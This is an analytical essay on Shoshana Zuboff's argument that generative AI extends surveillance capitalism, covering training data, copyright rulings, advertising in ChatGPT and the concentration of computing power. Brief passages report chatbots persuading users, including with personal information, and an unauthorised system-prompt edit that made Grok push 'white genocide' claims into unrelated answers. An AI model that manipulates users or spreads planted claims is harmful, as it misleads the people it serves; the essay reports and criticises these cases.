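# Shoshana Zuboff on generative AI as an extension of surveillance capitalism

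## Zuboff's theory and what she has said about AI since 2023

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), a study of how internet companies came to make money from records of what people do. She had been writing about computers and power since *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society summarized the 2019 book's thesis in a 2024 announcement of a lecture by Zuboff, saying that the users of digital technology are its raw material, rather than its customers or products.

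Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Zuboff has argued that generative AI extends surveillance capitalism. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content after training on very large collections of human-made material. She has said rather little about them, mostly aloud and often in passing. Each time she relies on a theory she finished before ChatGPT existed, so her remarks are hard to follow, and even harder to judge, without knowing that theory.

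### How surveillance capitalism works

Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material, turns it into data and sells predictions of behaviour. Her main example is Google.

When someone types "knee pain running" into a search engine, the engine needs those words to answer, and perhaps the person's language and rough location. It can also use what the person does next. If most people skip the top result and click on the third, the ranking was poor, and engineers can correct it. According to the book, Google in its first years used such data only to answer searches and improve the results, so the users who supplied the data benefited from its use.

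The same search leaves behind more data than search requires, such as the time, the device, the pause before a click, last week's queries and the site the person visited next. Zuboff calls this excess behavioural surplus, meaning data about people's behaviour beyond what is needed to run or improve the service they are using. Whether data is surplus depends on its use, so the same click counts as service data while it corrects the ranking and as surplus once it helps to target an advertisement.

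Zuboff described how Google came to use the surplus in CSPS's *GC Data Conference 2024* (2024), a public conversation that the Canada School of Public Service filmed and transcribed. During the dot-com collapse of 2000 and 2001, investors were leaving Silicon Valley, and Google's founders had an admired search engine that made no money. They considered charging for subscriptions and selling services to large companies. Then they discovered that they could predict what people would do next by analyzing together the traces those people left online, and that hardly anyone knew they were leaving them. Zuboff thinks Google had found something new to commodify, and she contrasts this with a 1980 conversation in which a Harvard professor worried to her that capitalism had nothing left to commodify.

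The company then computes what the person is likely to do next. Someone with knee pain who has spent a month searching for marathon schedules may soon buy shoes or see a physiotherapist. That estimate is a prediction product, a forecast of people's behaviour sold to businesses that gain from knowing or changing it. The buyer here might be a shoe shop. Zuboff said in Canada that companies can sell such forecasts "like barrels of oil and tons of wheat".

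In simplified form, Google's auction ranks advertisements by the advertiser's bid for a click multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will click. A clinic that bids $2 with a 1 per cent chance is worth 2 cents to Google each time its advertisement appears. A shoe shop that bids $1 with a 4 per cent chance is worth 4 cents, so it wins the space. The shop pays for a click and never receives the forecast, which stays inside Google. Zuboff's description of forecasts as "sold" is therefore imprecise, but this doesn't seriously weaken her argument, because the forecast makes the space worth buying.

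The last step matters most politically. A company that makes its money from forecasts has a reason to improve them. It can do this by gathering more data or by influencing people so that the forecasts come true, for example with a well-timed reminder or a discount that expires that night. In the CSPS conversation, Zuboff said that a firm dealing in "bets on the future of human behaviour" has to orient every aspect of its business toward making that behaviour "maximally predictable".

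This seems too strong. A person who will certainly never buy running shoes is perfectly predictable but worthless to the shop. In the arithmetic above, revenue rises with the chance of a click, not with the certainty of the estimate. Companies therefore have an incentive to move people towards acts that somebody will pay for. This is narrower than an interest in predictability itself, though it may well lead to many of the same interventions. Zuboff's evidence does not establish the broader interest either. She quotes Larry Page, one of Google's founders, as saying that the societal goal was always the main goal, and takes him to mean a society that companies have arranged for predictability, but the words she quotes do not require that reading.

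Zuboff (2019), writing in the journal *New Labor Forum*, held that surveillance capitalism had already spread from Silicon Valley to every economic sector. By 2024 her favourite example was the car. She told her Canadian audience that the 25 leading brands now all make their money from data and that the vehicle is a loss leader for collecting it. She cited research by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. But Mozilla had mainly examined the carmakers' privacy policies, which show what data a company reserves the right to collect (in some cases details of drivers' sex lives and genetic information) but not where its profits come from. Zuboff offered no evidence for her claim about how the carmakers make their money.

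### Instrumentarian power, and where AI already stood in the theory

A company that can forecast and nudge behaviour has what Zuboff calls instrumentarian power, which works by knowing and shaping behaviour through digital systems, without violence. The book distinguishes this from the power of totalitarian states, which used terror to make people believe. Instrumentarian power does not depend on belief, so it does not matter what the runner with the sore knee thinks of Google or the shoe shop, as long as she clicks. The methods of instrumentarian power are closer to those of behavioural psychology, and in Canada Zuboff spoke of companies that "herd", "tune" and "condition" people.

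AI was part of Zuboff's theory from the start. In her 2019 book, she uses "machine intelligence" to mean the computing that turns surplus into forecasts, and she treats it as surveillance capitalism's means of production, equivalent to the machinery in a factory. In 2019 that chiefly meant statistical models that estimated people's clicks and purchases out of their sight. The public uses ChatGPT directly, and it runs on a large language model, a system trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Zuboff therefore had to show that her account of AI also fitted a system with a rather different output.

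In the book, Zuboff does not condemn all collection of behavioural data. By her definition, a company that collects the data with permission and uses it only to improve its product is practising capitalism but not surveillance capitalism. A search engine is exempt, for example, if its users have agreed to let it learn from their clicks and it uses the clicks for nothing else. It loses the exemption if it passes the clicks to its advertising side or never asked for permission.

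Both conditions are less clear than they look. Zuboff evidently thinks permission requires more than a click, since she called the whole business "smoke and mirrors" when her host in Canada objected that users had pressed "I Accept". It is also unclear what counts as "its product". A company that uses old search logs to build a second, quite different service has improved something, but not the service the searcher was using.

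### The record since 2023

Zuboff's remarks on ChatGPT date back to a January 2023 Financial Times interview, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie*. She said ChatGPT had "shaken us up" and forced people to see how far AI had come "with virtually no law and democratic governance" to constrain it. The interviewer also paraphrased her as saying that AI's development has relied on stealing human data.

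The article also reports that Zuboff sees "its move against Google" as an "expansion" of surveillance capitalism. "Its" refers to Apple, and the next sentence discusses the privacy promises of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. In the reprint, however, the remark directly follows a quotation about ChatGPT, so a quick reader will think it refers to OpenAI. The interview is therefore no evidence that she was already calling ChatGPT an expansion of surveillance capitalism in January 2023.

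The following year, Zuboff explicitly connected generative AI to surveillance capitalism. In *Fool Me Twice*, a Harvard lecture subtitled "AI and Surveillance Capitalism's Second Coming", Zuboff (2024) said a new era began when generative AI reached consumers in 2023. She then described the same event as "a vast parade of groundhog days", in which the old sins return on a larger scale.

In Canada she sounded more dismissive. Her host asked about deepfakes, ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and what happens once people can no longer trust what they see and hear. She answered that no democracy could survive those conditions in the long run, then returned to history. She said that companies had been calling their systems AI since at least 2000, that people at Google had called the search engine "our AI", and that the AI of the past year had become "consumer marketing". She called this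 "another discussion" and did not pursue it. The two statements are compatible if she meant that generative AI is a new product of an old business, but she did not say so on stage. The remarks in the CSPS transcript about ChatGPT's record growth, and about existential risk as a distraction from nearer harms, are by her fellow speaker Jim Balsillie, co-founder of the company that made the BlackBerry.

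Several later appearances are more about the technology industry as a whole than about AI. Doc Society's *We can make the weather* (2024) is an eleven-minute talk that opened a meeting of storytellers on the effects of Big Tech. *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, her blog introduction from early 2025, is about "information oligarchs" and their alliance with the American president, and mentions AI only where she summarises other people's papers. She also joined a panel remotely at a fellows' meeting of Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, apparently in autumn 2025. Yoder's report on the panel for the Harvard Kennedy School quotes her on propaganda and on the decline of democracy since 2004. The school's announcement put "AI" in quotation marks, in keeping with her comment about marketing.

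Her plainest formulation, that AI is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand", appeared in the headline of an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País on 15 December 2025. The table also lists a podcast from the Harvard Kennedy School, a broadcast on the French public radio station France Culture and a live conversation held by The Citizens, a British campaign group. Her words are not on record for any of these three. The record for the podcast gives the date and a list of topics, and the records for the other two give only the date and venue.

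| Date | Venue | Form | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Financial Times, reprinted by The Irish Times | Interview, full text | ChatGPT a shock; almost no law governs AI |
| December 2023 | *Justice Matters*, Harvard Kennedy School | Podcast, description | AI and ChatGPT among the topics |
| 10 April 2024 | Harvard lecture, Zuboff | Abstract | Generative AI repeats and enlarges the old pattern |
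| 29 April 2024 (video published) | GC Data Conference, CSPS | Conversation, full transcript | An old industry label, now consumer marketing |
| May 2024 | France Culture | Radio broadcast | Date and venue only |
| 3 December 2024 | Doc Society | Talk, transcript | Main theme is Big Tech |
| Early 2025 | Carr Center blog, Zuboff | Essay, full text | Only in summaries of others' papers |
| May 2025 | The Citizens | Live conversation | Date and venue only |
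| Autumn 2025 (apparently) | Carr-Ryan Center panel | Report by Yoder | Main theme is information and democracy |
| 15 December 2025 | El País | Interview | AI continues surveillance capitalism |
| 12 July 2026 | El País, Zuboff | Essay | Main theme is democratic collapse; calls for abolition |

The most recent source is Zuboff's own essay, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (2026). It opens in November 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become president of the European Commission, came to Berlin to present her with a prize for the book and promised that in Europe new technologies would never mean new values. The newspaper filed the essay under OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as under Google and Facebook. The headline uses the phrase "totalitarians-for-profit", which is odd because Zuboff's theory carefully distinguishes instrumentarian from totalitarian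 power. She may now think the distinction matters less, or an editor may have wanted a stronger word.

In December 2025 Zuboff hoped to publish a book on AI in 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December 2026. It may be the untitled hardback that Profile Books, her British publisher, lists for 18 March 2027. The bookseller Blackwell's lists the same hardback for 24 September 2026, which has passed. The publisher's synopsis describes a "zero-sum death match" between surveillance capitalism and democracy but does not mention AI, so it may be a different book.

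That theme matches *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, a Russian-language book published in Moscow in 2025. Pobedonostsev reviewed it as Zuboff's new work in *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism*. The Russian book has 360 pages and Blackwell's lists the English one at 224, so it seems unlikely that one is a direct translation of the other, though page counts for unpublished books are often guesses.

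## The argument that generative AI extends surveillance capitalism

Zuboff has never set out step by step why generative AI belongs to surveillance capitalism. The argument below is reconstructed from her interviews and talks, and the numbering and wording are not hers.

1. Technology firms took data about people secretly and without asking.
2. Taking of that kind is theft, even where no law yet forbids it.
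3. Companies built today's AI from data taken in this way, with computing power and expertise that the taking paid for.
4. Therefore AI is the same economic order with new methods.

Zuboff has been most direct about secrecy. In the 2023 interview that The Irish Times reprinted, she said that companies knew from the start that their methods "had to be camouflaged from users, lest they provoke resistance". In the CSPS conversation, she said that secretly taking something from people and using it for your own advantage is "usually called stealing". Shortly before that, she had described how the companies worked out how to extract the data, then built the data centres and cornered the data scientists, until they controlled the world market in AI. The 2023 article also includes a link between AI and stolen data, but only in the interviewer's paraphrase.

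Zuboff stated the conclusion in a December 2025 interview with El País, where she described AI as surveillance capitalism with "new methodologies, but still based on theft". Her remark that Google's staff called their search engine "our AI" in about 2000 gives this conclusion some further support. If the industry has always called its forecasting systems "AI", chatbots may be only the latest products given that name. But the shared name is weak evidence, since two companies can both call their products "AI" and make money in quite different ways.

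Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion also requires the premise that the way an economic order gets its raw material is enough to define it. Someone who opens a bakery with stolen flour is a thief, but his business is still a bakery because he sells bread. Zuboff's 2019 definition had two parts, the taking of experience and the sale of forecasts, but "still based on theft" mentions only the taking. "Surveillance capitalism" therefore has two senses here, the narrow one of 2019 and a broad one that covers any uncompensated taking of human data.

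Zuboff's own theory also implies that a language model cannot be surveillance capitalism in itself. A photo caption in *'The goal is to automate us'* (Naughton, 2019) calls technology the puppet and surveillance capitalism the puppet master. On that view, only a company's way of making money from a model can be surveillance capitalism, so whether the term applies may differ between companies, or between two uses of one model.

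### Predicting words and predicting people

Both language models and advertising systems make predictions, which makes it tempting to treat them as the same machine. They predict different things.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text so far. During training, it receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.11. If it gave "Paris" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty over trillions of pieces of text. The model is predicting text, and a prediction that the next word is "Paris" has no buyers.

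An advertising system estimates the probability that a particular person, shown a particular advertisement in a particular situation, will click or buy. This estimate predicts a person's behavior, and an advertiser such as a shoe shop will pay for a better chance of that behavior. Only this kind of estimate is a prediction product in Zuboff's sense.

But a chatbot can do both. After the initial training, developers commonly train another model to estimate which of two answers people will prefer, then tune the chatbot to score well on that estimate. The estimate is a forecast of human behaviour, though the company keeps it for its own use. OpenAI also estimates whether a user is under 18. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the signals include the usual times of use, patterns of use over time and the topics a person discusses. OpenAI uses the result to protect children from advertisements,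 but the method is still the one Zuboff describes, because it infers something about people from traces they did not leave for that purpose.

There is also no technical obstacle to going further. A language model given a month of someone's conversations about marathon training can estimate how likely they are to buy shoes this week, then write the message most likely to persuade them to buy. Whether a company does this depends on how it earns its money.

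### Training on public web text

If a runner described her knee injury on a public forum in 2012, a company could copy the post, along with billions of other pages, and train a language model on it without asking her. It is less clear whether the company would be taking the post secretly, because she published it herself, but she could not have known about this use of it. She could not easily have found out later either, because OpenAI withheld the details of the training data from its technical report on GPT-4 (2023).

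Training on the runner's post fits only the broad sense of surveillance capitalism. She meant to produce the post, so it isn't behavioural surplus, which would be the traces she left while writing it. The company that trains on it sells access to a system that writes, rather than forecasts of what she will do.

The claim that surveillance paid for generative AI is also truer of some companies than others. It is plainly true of Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, because advertising paid for their AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic began without any advertising business and were funded by investors. They did benefit from the older companies, since Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and Google later invested in Anthropic. But saying that they benefited from the industry is a considerably weaker claim than saying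 that surveillance paid for ChatGPT.

US courts have mostly treated the question of whether the taking was theft as one of copyright. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He did not extend that protection to the more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded to keep in a permanent library. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training on protected work without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos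 Bibas had rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a start-up had used a rival's legal summaries to train a competing search tool that did not generate text.

These cases support Zuboff's argument less than the size of the settlement suggests. Alsup objected to where Anthropic got its copies. Under his ruling, a company may buy one second-hand copy of a book, scan it and train on it without paying the author. The Supreme Court also held in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) that bootleg recordings were not stolen goods under the federal stolen property statute, because infringing a copyright is not the same as taking a thing from its owner.

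The rulings don't refute her either, because she says the taking is theft even where the law allows it. Copyright also protects the wrong thing for her purposes, since it belongs to authors and publishers and covers the words they wrote. If the runner's brother had described her injury on the forum, he would own the copyright, even though the experience was hers. Zuboff's book has a better account of the wrong, which is that companies take people's right to decide what others may know about them. This account avoids the objection that copying a file leaves the original in place. But it makes the theft claim harder to apply to a novel, because the author has already decided that everyone may know what is in it.

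### Using chats to improve a model

Conversations with a chatbot are closer to the material Zuboff had in mind, because people produce them while using a service and often tell it things they would not publish. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford studied the privacy policies of six large US developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Anthropic had adopted this default only recently, in August 2025, when it asked its consumer users to choose whether to allow training and preset the switch to allow it. Developers generally don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer agrees.

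Zuboff's exception for service improvement seems to fit this case well, but much depends on whether a preset switch counts as permission. A user who reads the notice and leaves the switch on has probably agreed, while one who clicks past it to get back to her question has agreed in the sense that Zuboff dismissed in Canada. No switch can provide permission from the other people users discuss with chatbots. A woman who asks for advice about her sister's divorce can't give permission on her sister's behalf.

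A company that fails the permission test but uses the chats only to improve its chatbot still doesn't meet the second half of the 2019 definition, because it doesn't sell predictions of what the sisters will do. Its practice may well be wrong, for the reasons Zuboff gives, without being surveillance capitalism in the narrow sense.

### Advertising against conversations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to advertisements.

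Suppose a user asks for a training plan for her first marathon. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find advertisements that are close in meaning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidate advertisements. The system then checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and an auction sets the placement and price. All this runs separately from the model that writes the training plan. An advertiser such as a shoe shop never learns what she typed, and Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that it does not see the search queries either.

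OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says the system chooses advertisements for their "expected relevance and outcomes". A shop can bid for views or clicks, or have OpenAI optimise its campaign for purchases and other "conversions". To learn who bought, OpenAI offers shops a pixel, which is code that reports what visitors do on the shop's website. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that by August 2026 most campaigns used either per-click bidding or bidding optimised for outcomes.

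This fits the 2019 definition almost item by item. The runner's question is service data while ChatGPT uses it to write the plan, and it becomes surplus when the advertising system uses it. This happens even if she turns personalisation off, because the system still uses the current chat. OpenAI estimates what she will do, keeps the estimate, and sells ad space beneath the answer at a value that depends on that estimate. The company says it never sells user data to advertisers. That may be true, but Google's auction didn't require Google to give advertisers its forecasts either.

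OpenAI's advertising fits badly with the secrecy that Zuboff attributes to surveillance capitalism. The company labels the advertisements, explains on a public page which data it uses, and lets free users avoid advertisements if they accept fewer messages. It did not at first offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which the company asks users before personalising advertisements. Zuboff could call these choices more smoke and mirrors, and that criticism would be fair where a company has chosen the default setting. It is harder to justify where the company asks plainly and the user can refuse.

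The four-step argument treats two different practices as one. Training on public text most clearly involves taking without asking, but it doesn't involve selling forecasts, which companies do fairly openly. Meta perhaps comes closest to combining the two, but even it announced beforehand that it would use what people say to its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see. It began doing so in December 2025, initially excluding the European Union, Britain and South Korea, and people can opt out only by not using the assistant.

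Advertising is still a small part of the AI business outside the established advertising companies. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article on the launch, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its advertising revenue at a yearly rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. Most of the rest comes from subscriptions, business contracts and charges to software developers. Anthropic relies on the same three sources and says it will never put advertisements in Claude, its chatbot. Google, by contrast, has placed advertisements in its AI search results, and advertising made up about three quarters of its parent company's revenue in 2024. In the narrow sense, Google is a surveillance capitalist that also makes AI, Anthropic is not one, and OpenAI has recently become one in part.

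That part may grow. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's goals as $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. In September 2026, the company went beyond the labelled card under an answer and began testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that a business pays for and that talk with people who have clicked its advertisement. Unlike a card, such an agent can answer the runner's doubts about the price.

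Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the week the test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she expected the first version of the ads to follow the company's principles. But she worried that later versions would not, because OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She wrote that ChatGPT's users had created "an archive of human candor" partly because they believed they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda.

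Hitzig never calls this theft, and her argument is better for it. People gave the archive willingly, with one understanding of what it was for, and the company then gave itself a reason to use it for something else. Her argument shares the last step of Zuboff's theory, the pressure to improve forecasts and influence behaviour, but does not rely on Zuboff's claim about how the data was obtained. It is also a prediction that could turn out false. OpenAI still says that advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for time spent. Since February it has moved towards bidding on outcomes and sponsored conversations, which is the direction she feared, but these changes don't break either promise.

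### Is it a new kind of capitalism?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, published the best-known attack on Zuboff's theory, a long review called *Capitalism's New Clothes*, in The Baffler in 2019. He thinks her explanation is circular: companies extract data because they are surveillance capitalists, and they count as surveillance capitalists because they extract data. He argues that ordinary capitalism explains the extraction equally well, since firms want profit, fear their rivals, and will take any cheap input that helps, whether data or something else. By treating surveillance as a deviation, he argues, Zuboff is too easy on the rest of capitalism.

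Generative AI gives him a good example he did not have in 2019. Anthropic had no advertising business and no forecasts to sell, yet it downloaded millions of pirated books. Competition to build a better model seems enough to explain the downloads.

Zuboff can reply that she never denied the continuity. She told the Progressive Post, a European political magazine, that capitalism has always grown by bringing things from outside the market into it, and that surveillance capitalism follows this pattern with a difference. The difference has to lie in what the company sells, because a company that sells forecasts of behaviour has an interest in how people behave, while a publisher that underpays its authors has no particular interest in what its readers do.

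This seems a good reply for advertising in ChatGPT, but it doesn't apply to training on web text, which involves no such forecast. That leaves her with an awkward choice. If she keeps to the narrow sense, she can answer Morozov, but most of what AI companies currently earn falls outside her theory. The broad sense covers the whole industry but reduces her argument to the complaint that companies don't pay for their inputs, which is a very old complaint about capitalism and more or less how Morozov described her argument.

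Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner, objects to a different part of the theory. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argues that Zuboff believes the industry's sales talk about how well it can steer people, when its power really comes from monopoly. In *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, Larkin (2026) reports that Doctorow still wants people to be angry about monopoly and not "blindly terrified of AI". Some evidence supports him. When the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis had eBay stop paying for search advertisements on its own name, 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came back through the free results (2015). The advertisements had mostly reached people who would have visited eBay anyway, so a company can predict behaviour very accurately and still have almost no influence on it.

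Zuboff would presumably answer that even small effects matter at scale. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, so a nudge that influences one in a thousand of them would influence 1.2 million people. She could add that a chatbot, unlike a search advertisement, can argue.

Experiments suggest that chatbots can persuade, but the results are mixed on whether information about the person helps. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, and about as persuasive without them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one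 percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade and having it fill its answers with information had much larger effects. If that result holds generally, a chatbot could have much of the influence Zuboff fears with almost no data about the user, and limits on data collection would do little to prevent it. But both experiments tested political and social opinions in short conversations, and neither gave the model months of a person's private chats, which OpenAI's advertising system can now draw on.

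## Data, concentrated power and democracy

Zuboff told her Canadian audience that surveillance capitalism is about power rather than data or technology. She is more concerned with what a company can do once it can predict and influence the behavior of hundreds of millions of people than with how one advertisement affects one runner.

### How data becomes power

In the CSPS conversation, Zuboff described three kinds of power, each growing out of the one before. First, selling forecasts concentrates economic power. Her fellow speaker, Jim Balsillie, gave the usual explanation that data businesses tend towards monopoly because they gain from scale and know more than their customers. In Zuboff's account, the companies then need social power, because they have to intervene in people's lives to make behaviour more predictable. These interventions destabilise societies, she argued, and the companies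 use that weakness to "accrue more governance functions within our private domain".

*Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff 2022) illustrates the last step with an example from the pandemic. In spring 2020, Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system that stored the record of a person's contacts on that person's phone. Britain and France wanted central databases, but Apple would not loosen the iPhone restrictions that kept such apps from working properly, and Britain gave up its design in June. The two companies did overrule elected governments, but they did so by refusing to help a state gather data about its citizens, and many privacy researchers supported them. Their leverage came from owning the phones' operating systems and had little to do with predicting behaviour.

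The 2022 paper describes a looser sequence than the talk. In the paper, each new way of making money brings both social harm and a gain in governing power, so a company does not have to destabilise a society before taking over some government functions. This version is easier to defend because the US government had left the internet's rules largely to industry by 1997, before Google was a company.

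Zuboff places AI between the companies' economic power and their social power. She said in Canada that they came to control "artificial intelligence, computational knowledge production" by cornering the supply of data scientists, microchips, servers and data centres. She seems to mean knowledge that only a computer processing many people's records can produce, such as which of a million runners are about to give up running. In her chronology, the companies spent most of their first decade acquiring this knowledge and the second learning to turn it into power.

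### Three questions for a chatbot

Zuboff reduces the politics of knowledge to three questions: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides who knows? According to the 2022 paper, they concern how knowledge is distributed, what authority governs its distribution and what power sustains that authority. In her Doc Society talk, Zuboff said that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple hold the answers, though nobody elected them to govern.

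Suppose the runner asks a chatbot whether a steroid injection in her knee is safe. She learns something from the answer. This differs from the advertising systems Zuboff wrote about, in which Google never showed a searcher its estimate of what she would buy. But the chatbot's company can learn far more than the runner does from one answer, because it can study what hundreds of millions of people ask, fear and plan.

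A chatbot company's employees decide much of what its users get to know. They choose the training text, set the standards for grading answers, and write the system prompt, a standing instruction that the chatbot receives before each conversation. *Minds at stake* (Shahghasemi, 2026), which applies Zuboff's questions to chatbots, adds that AI answers often replace the sources that search results would point to. This is less true now that the main chatbots search the web and link to what they find, though a reader who is satisfied with the answer has little reason to follow the links.

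In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. One edit had changed what many people read, and Musk has ultimate authority over whoever makes such edits at xAI. Zuboff made a similar point about him in January 2023, a few months after he bought Twitter, when she said that people's ability "to know what's true and what's false" was challenged daily, depending on his decisions (Fortune, 2023). At other companies, a board and its investors have ultimate authority, within legal limits.

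### Do five companies control AI?

Zuboff's list of five does not include Musk's companies, OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Google, make the strongest models, and Shahghasemi cites an estimate that the two start-ups took 14 per cent of the world's venture capital in 2025. The article gives ChatGPT about 80 per cent of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini about 2 per cent. But it reports roughly 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini, so the market shares must measure something other than users.

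Zuboff's list is more accurate about who owns the computers. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. That October, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, in a deal that left Microsoft owning about 27 per cent of OpenAI. Anthropic had by then raised $8 billion from Amazon and about $3 billion from Google, and it rents computing from both. In February 2026, Amazon said it would spend about $200 billion on capital investments that year.

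Apple doesn't fit the list well because it agreed in January 2026 to base its next models on Gemini, which makes it partly Google's customer in this market. Zuboff's remark about cornering the chips also omits Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, many of them to companies she names.

Owning the computers gives a company a different kind of power from owning the model. Microsoft could badly damage OpenAI by cutting off its computing, but it does not decide what ChatGPT tells its users. Both start-ups now also buy computing from several competing providers, which gives each provider less power over them.

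Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba loosen that hold further by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter such a model. A 2025 study by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in an average week, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to try different models, so the share elsewhere is probably lower. A hospital that runs one of these models on its own machines doesn't have to send its patients' questions to another company, which changes the answer to Zuboff's question "who knows?". But the original developer has still made many of the choices that shape the model's answers, and a hospital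 without suitable machines will probably rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Zuboff is therefore roughly right about computing power, at least for four of her five companies, and wrong about the models. The surveillance capitalists of 2019 rent computing power to much of the AI industry, but they don't run the whole industry.

### Fusion scenarios

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff warned that corporate and government surveillance might merge. After the 2024 American election, she thought this was happening. In her early 2025 essay, she described a "fusion scenario" as a bargain in which the companies use their information power to serve the state, and the state renews their "license to steal any and all human data". She wrote that the companies also get protection from the law, including other countries' laws.

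There is good evidence that the government has offered technology companies protection. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge states' AI laws in court. *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* (Hart-Landsberg, 2026) quotes the news website Axios, which described Trump's "all-in alliance" with tech billionaires and AI companies.

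The evidence that companies have handed over their information power in return is weaker. An opinion article in Common Dreams describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Musk led at first, began combining tax, Social Security and other records in one database after a March 2025 order to share data across agencies. This could be dangerous, but the government already held those records. A story Zuboff told in Canada about Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, is closer to what she means by fusion. By her account, he publicly thanked Facebook, Google and others for collecting the data his agency wanted. But that was in 2013, so either fusion is much older than the alliance with Trump or the alliance is something other than fusion.

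In 2026 the government also acted against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply-chain risk. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described these controls in an October article as part of a "de facto" licensing system. OpenAI also limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

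The Pentagon dispute is evidence both for and against a fusion of companies and state. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance, and suffers for it, is hardly fused with the state. But the government was demanding the freedom to do roughly what Zuboff fears. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day, though it said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. None of these measures limited the companies' collection of data, which is the licence Zuboff was writing about. The relationship looks more like patronage than a merger, since the president can withdraw his favours from a company that displeases him.

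### The fall in the number of people living in democracies

According to Yoder, Zuboff said at the Carr-Ryan panel that 51 per cent of the world's population lived in democracies in 2004 and 28 per cent in 2024. She added, "This is causality." The summary above her July 2026 essay similarly attributes the collapse of democracy around the world to "a group of corporate power brokers".

Her figures are accurate. They come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgements of thousands of experts, and appear in *Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025). V-Dem's researchers sort countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies, and the share is the percentage of people living in either kind of democracy. When a country's score crosses the line between autocracy and democracy, its whole population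 therefore moves into or out of that share, even if the score has changed only slightly.

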